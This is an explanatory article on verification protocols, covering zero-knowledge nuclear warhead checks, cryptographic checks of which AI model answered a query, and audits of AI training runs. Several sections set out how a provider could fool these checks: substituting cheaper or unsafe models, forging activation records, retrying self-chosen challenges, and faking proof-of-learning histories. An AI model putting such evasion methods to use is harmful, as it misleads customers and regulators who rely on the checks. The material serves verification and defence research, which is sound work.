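Inspectors can check a few agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly which properties a fake needs to have. A stricter approach compares the item with a reference item that the inspector already believes is a real warhead. This requires detailed measurements, which are secret. Engineers have therefore proposed information barriers, sealed electronic systems that measure the item and show only a green or a red light. But the host has to be sure that the electronics don't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that the light isn't always green. Neither can easily check a chip with millions of components.

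### Marbles in buckets

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their alternative with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the totals match.

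If the bags actually hold 20 and 15 marbles, Alice can prepare one pair of buckets with 100 and 105, so that both totals are 120. This works only if Bob leaves that pair unopened, which happens with probability 1/10.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the buckets with neutron detectors. The inspector chooses which prepared detector goes with which item instead of opening any before use, because their contents would reveal the warhead's design.

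### Filling in the negative

If a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead, dense parts block more neutrons than light ones, and detectors behind it record an image like an X-ray. The protocol adds the negative of this image in advance, so that the two together are blank. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the steps roughly as follows:

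1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. The host brings it and the item under test to the inspection site in sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a number N, the count that a detector would record with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector announces how she wants the containers turned and where she wants the detectors.
4. The host works out how many neutrons a real warhead would let through to each position. It secretly preloads two detectors for that position with the rest of N and covers them so that she can't read them.
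5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair to use on the reference item and which on the test item.
6. The host exposes both items to the beam, and the inspector reads the detectors. If the items match, every detector should show about N.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid heated past its boiling point. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. New bubbles therefore add to those already there without any electronics, and a camera can count them afterwards.

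Suppose N is 1,000 and a real warhead lets through 400 counts at some position, while a fake lets through 550. An honest host preloads both detectors with 600. A host with a fake could preload one with 450, hoping the inspector uses it on the fake.

| Test item | Preloads | Inspector's choice | Reference item shows | Test item shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 600 and 600 | Either | 1,000 | 1,000 |
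| Fake | 600 and 600 | Either | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Fake | 450 and 450 | Either | 850 | 1,000 |
| Fake | 600 and 450 | As the host hoped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fake | 600 and 450 | The other way round | 850 | 1,150 |

A preload that hides the fake gives the wrong count on the reference item. The host therefore needs one preload of each kind, and passes only if the inspector matches them to the right items, which happens half the time. If she makes one choice for a whole array of detectors and the host prepares new arrays for each round, the host passes five rounds with probability 1/32. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%. If she chooses separately for each pair of detectors, as in the steps above, a fake that differs clearly at ten positions has about one chance in a thousand of passing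 a single round.

The host could also preload both detectors with 525, halfway between the two values. The totals would then be 925 and 1,075. Each is off by only about 2.4 times the normal random variation, so one detector might not expose the fake, but many detectors or repeated tests would.

### Hiding the noise

Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that should record 1,000 counts will usually be off by about 30. For counts like these, the variance, a measure of spread, equals the average, and the typical deviation is the square root of the variance.

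The spread of the totals could reveal the secret. Suppose the host put exactly 600 bubbles in every detector for the position in the example. The totals would still average 1,000, but only the 400 counts from the beam would vary, so the typical deviation would be √400 = 20 instead of √1,000 ≈ 32. An inspector who saw enough totals could calculate the 400 from their spread and, by doing this for every position, could reconstruct the image.

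The preload must therefore vary at random too, as it does if the host makes it with a neutron beam. The preload then has a variance of 600 and the inspection adds another 400, so the total has a variance of 1,000 whatever the warhead's design. The inspector could have produced such numbers herself without seeing a warhead, which is the same reason a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing.

The host also has to know the preload accurately. If it relies on a single noisy image of a warhead, its preloads will all contain the same small errors, and these could show up once the inspector has checked many items. Averaging more images reduces the errors.

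### Simulated thefts and a test with metal cubes

Glaser and colleagues first tried the protocol in computer simulations, using a model of the British Test Object, a set of concentric rings that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. The object contains 7.75 kg of tungsten but no nuclear material. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System*, they replaced the tungsten with lead and set N at 1,000. A simple statistical test using 60 to 65 detectors missed the lead version less than 1% of the time, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of valid items. The inspector would test flagged items again to clear the valid ones.

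The later simulations included subtler changes, such as removing 543 grams of tungsten, about 7% of the total, from one part of the outer ring. Glaser and Goldston also simulated a plutonium sphere 8 cm across and a fake of the same size with 81.2% plutonium-239 instead of 93.7%. For these they used much lower-energy neutrons, because similar isotopes are hard to tell apart with very fast ones.

In 2016 a team at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tested the measurement with real neutrons. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. They preloaded the detectors to match one arrangement, then measured that arrangement and four fakes. Each result combined ten exposures, for a total N of 1,191.

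| Arrangement under the hood | Chance that a valid item would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added or removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail if the parties accepted a 5% rate of false alarms but pass if they insisted on 1%. To catch it at 1%, they would need to repeat the test or count more bubbles. The experiment used one orientation and one neutron energy. It also used only preloads that matched the reference, so it tested the measurement but not the inspector's choice.

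### A foil that scrambles the count

Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed a different method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the item, and each isotope in it absorbs X-rays of particular energies. The beam then hits a foil containing some of the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil absorbs what is left at those energies and gives off new X-rays, which a single detector counts.

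The count depends on both the item and the foil, so the inspector can't tell how much each contributed. But if the foil stays the same, two identical items should give the same count. The inspector compares the reference item and the test item in several random orientations. The host doesn't have to predict an image and preload its negative, and the method can distinguish isotopes that look alike in fast-neutron measurements. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested the method on stand-ins for real and fake warheads and told them apart with high confidence in realistic measurement times.

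An inspector can learn little about an object's shape from a single count, but a lot from many counts together. Fichtlscherer and colleagues reconstructed simple layered spheres from 1,030 simulated readings with 1% noise. They assumed that the object was symmetrical, that its centre was known, and that there was no foil, so their result doesn't break the full method. It is still a good reason to limit how many orientations the inspector can ask for.

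### Which instrument to take apart

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host worries that an instrument supplied by the inspector contains a hidden recorder, and the inspector worries that one supplied by the host is rigged to approve fakes. Taking an instrument apart would settle the question but make the instrument unusable.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest a solution that they credit to Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. The inspector's side supplies n copies of the instrument. The host picks n − 2 of them and takes them apart, and the parties use the other two. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so if the inspector's side has tampered with two copies, the chance that exactly those two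 survive is

2 / [n(n − 1)].

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45. The formula assumes that the cheater needs both surviving instruments to be tampered with. If one hidden recorder is enough, a single tampered copy survives with probability 2/n, or 20% with ten copies, and the host would need 200 copies to reduce that chance to 1%.

The same rule works in the other direction. In the Princeton design, the host makes the bubble detectors, and the inspector picks some for the inspection and can take the others home to test. The host can't be sure that she won't test any it has rigged. The idea could also apply to AI chips.

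Simpler instruments make inspection easier. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit from about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or test separately. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in two short time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window, and neither of the uranium isotopes tested does in the other. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. The test used thin plates, and the main result came from two days when the neutron source was stable. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested fakes with the right materials in the wrong shape, or worked out a full procedure for certifying the equipment.

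### Where the first real warhead comes from

The comparison shows only that the items match, so all of them could pass even if they were empty containers. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point this out in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They saw no way to avoid needing a reference item that the inspector has some other reason to trust.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile that is ready for use. To be confident of supplying a fake, the host would have to put fakes on most of its missiles, which would weaken its own defences. This argument is fairly strong if the inspector can choose freely, but it rests on military incentives rather than a measurement. The reference warhead also has to be present at every later inspection, so the parties must guard it, perhaps for years, in a way that satisfies both. If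 the host swaps it for a fake, later fakes of the same kind will match it.

Even a perfect reference item can't show that the host has declared all its warheads. Glaser and Goldston call this issue "(very) important" but leave it outside the protocol.

### Changing the detectors or the beam

The inspector's choice protects her only if the host can't change the preloads afterwards. About ten minutes at high pressure turns the bubbles in a detector back into droplets, so a host left alone with the detectors could erase the preloads and make new ones. The inspector therefore has to keep the detectors in sight from when she chooses until she has read them. Both sides also monitor the neutron beam with their own equipment.

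The beam is also a risk for the host. If it failed to switch on, the detectors would contain only the preloads, and the inspector would see the complete negative of the warhead. Marleau and colleagues describe smaller leaks. A slightly short exposure leaves a faint trace of the negative, and a slightly misplaced container produces visible edges. These traces may be too weak to notice in one inspection but could add up over many. A failed test also reveals information, so it is hard to demonstrate that the equipment can reject a fake.

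One remedy is to mix up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector can still see whether the counts cluster around N but can't turn them into an image. Another is to let the host look first. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film, which works as a commitment. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if they contain no secrets. The inspector compares the released detectors with the photographs.

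But Marleau and colleagues warn that the inspector's choice protects less against cheating if the host can withhold results. A host whose false preloads ended up on the wrong items could blame a misaligned container and ask to start again. If it could restart without limit, a trick that works half the time would take two attempts on average to succeed. The treaty would have to limit restarts or count them as failures.

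Repetition also takes much longer than in cryptography. A computer can run 40 rounds of a proof almost instantly, whereas one neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours. Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per object. The protocol may therefore have to rely partly on deterrence, as covert security does. The Princeton team estimated that, with ten items including the reference, the host would have up to a 19% chance of getting away with fakes if a single mismatched measurement goes unnoticed 10% of the time. They thought the risk of being caught might still deter the host.

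Other countries may also want proof, but a zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who asks the questions. Marleau and colleagues note that this is a drawback in arms control, where outsiders want to know that the host and the inspector aren't colluding.

### Still waiting for a treaty

In the Black Sea Experiment of 1989, the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to take part in measurements that included a nuclear warhead's gamma rays. The experiment didn't hide the results, which gave the public some of its most precise knowledge of how a real warhead is built.

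So far, the protocols that hide the results have been tested on cubes, plates and other stand-ins for warheads. Princeton University (2016) listed several problems to solve before anyone uses neutron beams on real warheads, including safety, custody of the preloaded detectors and how to confirm the reference item. The plasma laboratory was then developing a follow-up experiment with nuclear materials of the same shape but different isotopes. Kowitt and colleagues have since run tests with weapons-grade uranium, but they had no plutonium.

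New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Fichtlscherer and colleagues write that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force and that the number of weapons is rising after decades of cuts. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no country has tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another. Research continues in the United States and China, and a partnership of more than 25 countries is developing inspection methods for a future treaty.

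## Checking which AI model produced an answer

Someone who buys answers from an AI company has a problem similar to that of a warhead inspector, who has to check a sealed container without learning what is in it. Suppose Bob pays Alice for answers from her best AI model. She could save money by answering some of his questions with a smaller model, and he would see only the text. He can't easily run the model himself to compare, because large models need far more computing power than most customers have, and many companies keep theirs secret.

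Providers may also swap models for reasons other than cost. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider providers who substitute a version without safety training, so that it refuses fewer requests, or a version trained on data they had no right to use. A provider could also show auditors an unbiased model and give customers a biased one.

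A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains layers of simple units called neurons. Weights are numbers, learned in training, that set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons it feeds into. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a particular input. Inference means running the trained model, which computes activations layer by layer and uses the last layer to pick the next token.

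### Running the model again

If Bob has a copy of the model, or can hire an auditor who has one, he can run it on the same question and compare the answers. But two honest runs may not match, because models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates. Alice and Bob can deal with this by agreeing on a seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

Rounding is harder to deal with. A computer rounds after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models split long sums among many small units, and the order can differ between chips or even between runs.

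The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally good tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) repeatedly ran a fixed model on the same input, and 4 of the 20 repeat runs gave different tokens. If Bob treated every mismatch as fraud, he would often accuse an honest provider.

*DiFR* (2025) proposes Token-DiFR, which measures how far each of Alice's tokens is from the one Bob would have picked with the same seed. In a common sampling method, the model gives every possible token a score, the sampler adds a random number generated from the seed to each score, and then it picks the token with the highest total. Suppose Bob's totals are 5.20 for "large", 5.19 for "big" and 1.30 for "purple". If Alice returned "big", her token falls short of the highest total by only 0.01, which rounding could explain.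 "Purple" would fall short by 3.90, which rounding almost certainly can't explain.

A compressed version of the right model will mostly produce small shortfalls, but more of them than rounding would, so Bob has to collect scores over many tokens. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, Token-DiFR reliably detected every misconfiguration within a few thousand tokens, or several pages of text. It also detected major misconfigurations when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs.

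A simpler test measures only how likely Alice's token was according to Bob's model. That test provides weaker evidence, because an honest model sometimes picks an unlikely token. If they share the seed, Bob can tell which unlikely tokens to expect. But Alice must not be able to choose the seed after she has an answer. Otherwise, for a one-word answer, she could try seeds until she found one that would make the real model give the same word as her cheap model.

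Rerunning the model is a good check if its weights are public. Otherwise, Alice has to trust someone with her weights, and that person needs enough computing power to run the model.

### Following one path back to the question

Anchuri and colleagues describe a way for Bob to check a small part of the computation without running the model. It relies on the rule that turns the activations of one layer into those of the next. If neurons i feed into neuron j, then

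aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the link from i to j, and φ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 3 feed into a third, with weights 0.5 and 1. The third should have an activation of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If Alice used a different model in which the second weight is 0.9, her record will show 3.7, and Bob can see that something is wrong.

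The protocol works as follows:

1. After training, somebody publishes a commitment to the model's weights, in the form of a Merkle tree. Bob has to trust that it commits to the right model.
2. Alice answers Bob's question and sends him the answer with a commitment to all the activations.
3. Bob sends a random challenge. It picks a neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
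4. For each neuron on this path, Alice opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those links.
5. Bob checks the openings against the two commitments and recomputes every neuron on the path. He accepts the answer if they all match.

Anchuri and colleagues found that checking a few neurons at random from anywhere in the model works badly, because two related models often do nearly the same thing in their early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. A randomly chosen early neuron will probably pass even if the answer is wrong.

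Isolated checks also miss the case where Alice runs the right model on a question Bob never asked. Every neuron would then follow correctly from the ones before it, except where the record has to match Bob's actual question. A path always passes through the late layers and ends at the real input, so it covers both places where a false record is likely to show.

The path test is fast for Alice. On Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and each opening took about 0.007 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the model. Bob needed about 12 milliseconds to check the proof. The proof was around 3.4 megabytes, mostly because it contains thousands of activations and weights for each step of the path.

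### How well does a path expose a different model?

Anchuri and colleagues first trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Both recognized dogs well, so their outputs alone would have revealed little about which model was running. The researchers then gave both models the same 3,522 pictures of dogs, followed 50 random paths for each picture, and measured how much the values along a path changed when they put one model's activations into the other. The average difference along a path was never below 0.070.

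They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model Meta made it from. The two models' weights differ by only about 5%. Over 25 short texts, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

A cheater can also run a cheap model and then invent activations to match its answer. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Searching for a matching input.** The attacker adjusts the model's input step by step until the right model gives the false answer. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers checked more than three million paths through the resulting records, and none came closer than 0.373 to the real activations.
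- **Working backwards.** The attacker starts from the false answer and inverts each layer in turn. On a tiny network for classifying irises, no forgery came within 0.0001 of the real activations in every layer, but 73% came within 0.1.
- **Swapping tokens.** The attacker takes the real model's output, swaps the scores of its most and least likely tokens, and adjusts the early activations to fit. This came much closer, with a smallest difference of 0.031.

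The results for the iris network depend heavily on the tolerance. Bob has to allow some error because of rounding, but if he allows too much, forgeries pass. Small errors can also accumulate, so the answer can be wrong even if every step is nearly right. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer the network's final output.

These measurements also differ from Bob's test. They show how far Alice's activations are from the ones the right model would have produced for the same question, but Bob never sees the right model's activations. He checks only whether each opened activation follows from the ones before it. A forged record could be far from the real one and still be consistent along most paths, so the large differences are encouraging but don't prove that he would reject it.

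Anchuri and colleagues claim a guarantee mainly against a provider who runs a substantially different model and commits to what that model actually computed. They leave open whether the test can stop a provider who invents both the answer and the record. Checking one path offers little protection against such a provider. If Alice falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through it. Bob would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of checking that neuron, which would take almost 10 gigabytes if each path needs its own proof.

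They also describe a stronger check for the case where Bob asks two providers and at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the providers compare their records by repeated halving, as in disputes over deposits, to find the first activation that differs. A referee then recomputes only that activation. A record of 50 million activations takes about 26 comparisons. But honest providers have to produce exactly the same numbers, or the search may stop at a harmless rounding difference.

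### Proving some of the layers

Alice can also give a cryptographic proof for larger pieces of the computation instead of opening single neurons. In Lim and Yong's protocol, she divides the model into chunks, most of which cover about half of one of the model's repeating blocks. She commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and a random challenge then selects some of the chunks. For each selected chunk, she proves that its input values produce its output values. She must also always prove the first and last chunks, which ties the record to Bob's question and the answer he received.

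Lim and Yong tested different numbers of selected chunks on a single run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. It has 47 chunks, 45 of which can be randomly selected.

| Chunks selected at random | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of selecting one particular bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 seconds | 0.07 MB | 0% |
| 2 | 159 seconds | 1.3 MB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 277 seconds | 1.8 MB | 11.1% |
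| 10 | 325 seconds | 5.1 MB | 22.2% |
| All 45 | 1,256 seconds | 26 MB | 100% |

Lim and Yong made only one measurement per row, and some chunks take longer to prove than others, so the times are rough. They also work for a company that plans to use the protocol.

One completed run used Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and was divided into 163 chunks. Committing to all the boundaries and proving five chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Three of the five chunks were selected at random from a pool of 161, so a single bad chunk in that pool had a 3/161 chance of being found, or about 1.9%. Finding it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. Even if Bob audited every answer, he would need to fine Alice more than 50 times what she gains from cheating to deter her.

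Random checks are much more likely to catch a provider who wants to save money than one who wants to change a single answer. To save much computing, Alice has to skip many chunks, and the values she makes up for them will probably be wrong. If 80 of the 161 chunks are wrong, three random picks find at least one about seven times out of eight. But to change one answer, she can run almost the whole model honestly and falsify a single chunk near the end, which three picks would probably miss.

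Proving takes almost as long for a short text as for a slightly longer one, because most of the work depends on the model's weights. Alice can therefore save time by combining several customers' questions in one proof. Twelve questions took 182 seconds together, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But all twelve then depend on the same random selection, so Bob can't count them as twelve independent audits.

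The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one Alice advertises. Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so Lim and Yong first convert the model's weights and activations. Their first attempt kept too little precision and produced nonsense. With more precision, the converted TinyLlama agreed with the original on the most likely next token about 85% of the time, over 334,705 positions in a standard test text. A valid proof shows that the selected parts of the converted model ran correctly, but not that the original would have given the same answer. The conversion also makes the computation slow. Producing the 70B model's record took 13.5 hours.

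*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) samples answers as well as layers. The protocol helps Alice decide whether to buy a dataset from Bob. They run her model on a sample of his data and calculate how useful the data would be for training. The result combines many model outputs, so a cheater has to falsify a fair number of them to change it much.

Suppose there are 100 outputs from a model with ten layers, and a cheater falsifies one layer in each of ten outputs. The verifier picks 25 outputs at random and asks for zero-knowledge proofs of six random layers in each. A given false output is among the 25 with probability 1/4, and its bad layer is among the six with probability 6/10, so the verifier finds it 15% of the time. All ten escape with a probability of roughly

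0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%.

Wong and colleagues put the chance of detection at more than 80% when the verifier checks 15% of the layer computations. The chance falls to 15% if only one output is false.

The tests used small image models with between about 4,000 and 1.7 million weights. The protocol took between 45 seconds and 15 minutes, not counting preparation, which took longer. To reduce the work involved, Alice splits her model into three parts and gives Bob the weights of the middle part. Bob can run that part himself, but he must then prove to Alice that he ran it correctly.

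### Proving every step

A full cryptographic proof covers every step of the computation, so Alice can't hide even one false neuron among thousands of correct ones. It can also be zero-knowledge, which keeps the weights secret. But full proofs are slow to generate. Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM, a 2024 proof system for language models, on Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long as committing to the activations for the path test. It was much smaller, though, at 183 kilobytes.

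| Check | Main cost | What it catches | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model, with Token-DiFR | A second run of the model | Every misconfiguration tested on Llama 3.1 8B, within a few thousand tokens | All the weights, the question and the answer |
| One random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Milliseconds, plus a 3.4 MB proof | Probably a substantially different model, but rarely one false neuron | Weights and activations along the path |
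| Some chunks (Lim and Yong) | 21 minutes for five chunks of a 70B model | Widespread changes, but a single bad chunk only 1.9% of the time | No weights directly, but the proofs may leak information |
| Some layers of some outputs (Wong and colleagues) | Proofs for 15% of the layer computations in the example | Over 80% of attempts to falsify a tenth of the outputs | The weights of the middle part of the model |
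| Full proof (zkLLM) | 388 seconds for a 7B model | Any false step, with near certainty | Nothing beyond the question, the answer and the proof |

Alice can reduce the computing needed for full proofs by proving only a few answers, chosen at random after she has delivered them. Suppose a proof takes 80 times as much computing as the answer itself. This is optimistic for most published systems, as Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. If Alice proves one answer in 1,000, the proofs add 80/1,000, or 8%, to her computing.

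| Share of answers proved | Added cost if a proof takes 80 times the computing | Added cost if it takes 1,000 times | Chance that one altered answer escapes | Altered answers before a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1,000% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 100% | 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 10% | 99.99% | About 30,000 |

A company that secretly gives all its customers a cheaper model may produce 3,000 answers within minutes, so proving a random one in 1,000 should catch it quickly. But someone who alters a single important answer, for example by changing medical advice or adding a hidden flaw to code, will escape 99.9% of the time, because even a strong proof covers only the answers selected. If one answer matters enough, Bob should pay for a proof of that answer instead of relying on random selection.

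### Keeping the provider from seeing the audit coming

All these sampling methods fail if Alice can tell which answers Bob will check. If he sends special test questions, she may recognize them and use the right model only for those. Bob is safer if Alice commits to a record of every answer and he then chooses which ordinary answers to check. She has to commit before he chooses, because otherwise she could run the right model afterwards for just those answers.

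This means she has to keep her records for a while. The activations that Anchuri and colleagues committed to for one run of Llama-2-7B fill about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. She could save space by deleting them and running the model again if Bob selects that answer. But if rounding changes even one activation, the new record won't match her commitment, and she will look as if she cheated.

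Alice mustn't choose the challenge either. If she derives it by hashing her own commitment, she can retry in private until it misses the bad chunks, as with other Fiat–Shamir proofs. Lim and Yong measured this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, because Alice only had to change one set of boundary values, without rerunning the model. With two bad chunks among 25 and ten selected, she needed three attempts on average.

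Their remedy is to take the challenge from outside, for example from a public source of random numbers, after an independent service has recorded Alice's commitment. The service must accept only one commitment per question, or Alice could register many and use whichever one suited the challenge. Bob also needs a rule for cases where Alice sees an unfavourable selection and claims that her server has crashed. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside challenge, but they haven't built the recording service.

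Even then, Bob knows only that Alice used the weights in the published commitment. He needs someone he trusts to confirm that those weights belong to the model he is paying for. If the weights are secret, Alice could commit to a model that takes almost no computation to run, and every proof about it would still be valid. Lim and Yong cite a 2026 attack of this kind, called Hollow-LLM.

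## Checking how an AI model was trained

Even if Bob knows which weights produced an answer, he can't tell from them how Alice made the model. She might have trained it on stolen data or hacking manuals, or used more computing power than a law or treaty allows. To find out, he needs a record of the training run and a way to check that the record is genuine.

### A chain of saved weights

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss), and changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

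The weights after a training step depend only on the weights before it, the batch of examples, and settings such as the random seed. Bob can therefore cut the record into segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and check any segment without rerunning the others. He loads the segment's first checkpoint, repeats the training on the data Alice says she used, and compares the result with her next checkpoint.

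Suppose the record has 10,000 segments and Bob reruns 50 of them at random, which takes 0.5% of the computing power Alice used. The usual detection formula gives these results:

| Segments Alice altered | Chance that Bob misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 (1% of the run) | 60% |
| 1,000 (10% of the run) | 0.5% |

He would have to rerun almost 300 segments to have a 95% chance of catching her if she alters 1% of the run. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes an altered segment, which has proved the hardest part to guarantee.

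Alice could also hand over a perfect record of a different, harmless run, so Bob needs evidence that the record matches what her chips were doing.

### Snapshots on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes getting this evidence from the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly freezes it and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip stores the hash where Alice can't change it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
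2. Alice keeps a full record of every training run, including data, settings and checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of it.
3. The inspectors pick some of her chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, Alice has to identify a training run that would have produced those weights.
5. She then loads the real record onto computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspectors rerun some randomly chosen segments there and check whether the run followed the rules, without seeing her data.

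The snapshots have to come at random moments, because otherwise Alice could load false weights just before each one. She also has to commit to her record before she knows which tests the inspectors will use. Shavit suggests they keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how many an illegal run would occupy. Suppose Alice owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The legal limit is the amount of computing that Google used to train its PaLM model, and she secretly uses twice that. Snapshots from the first half of the run don't prove a violation, because she could have stopped at the limit. The second half takes at least 29,600 chip-days, so if she finishes it in 30 days, it occupies about 987 chips, or 1% of the total.

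If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in those 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore incriminates her with a probability of about 0.94%. To catch her with 90% probability, the inspectors need

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0094) ≈ 244

chips a month, or almost 3,000 a year. Spreading the run over a year would use fewer chips but barely help her, because each chip would then face a dozen rounds of inspection.

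Shavit's own estimates show how quickly the work shrinks as the limit rises:

| Limit on training, in arithmetic operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimates that enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Faster chips would mean more inspections, since a developer could then hide an illegal training run on fewer chips.

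This is only a design. Among other things, it needs chips with suitable security features and a way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. It also can't detect training on chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit left the problem of reliably detecting forged records to future research, and earlier attempts to solve it had gone badly.

### Forged records that passed

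The idea of rerunning segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to help a developer whose model had been stolen prove that she had trained it. The thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing training history would take at least as much work as training the model.

Because chips round numbers differently, rerunning honest training doesn't produce exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts any result within a fixed distance of the recorded checkpoint. To save work, he can rerun only the parts of the record where the weights changed most, on the assumption that forgeries contain unusually large changes.

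Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could forge passing records with much less computation than training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get one of these attacks to work, and found that another worked only if the attacker could choose the spacing of the checkpoints. But they also found forgeries that took even less computation and worked without that control.

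The fixed tolerance is one weakness. Suppose Bob accepts any difference of up to 1 unit. If an honest segment moves the weights by 50 units, his rerun has to land within 2% of that distance, which is a strict test. But if the record claims that the weights moved by only 0.3 units, almost any calculation that hardly moves them will pass. A forger can build a whole history from such segments without doing the training.

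The other weakness is that Bob checks only the largest changes, so the forger can predict which segments Bob will rerun and make those genuine. Choosing segments at random prevents this, but Bob will again miss most small alterations.

Fang and colleagues suggested making the tolerance proportional to the size of the change. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

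An inspector probably faces a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve. They consider a thief who wants to spend less than the cost of training and doesn't know how the model was really trained. Alice knows how she trained her model, and she might be willing to pay for a second training run if it helped her hide the first.

### Which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines several checks to make forgery harder. Like Shavit's proposal, it assumes a covert adversary.

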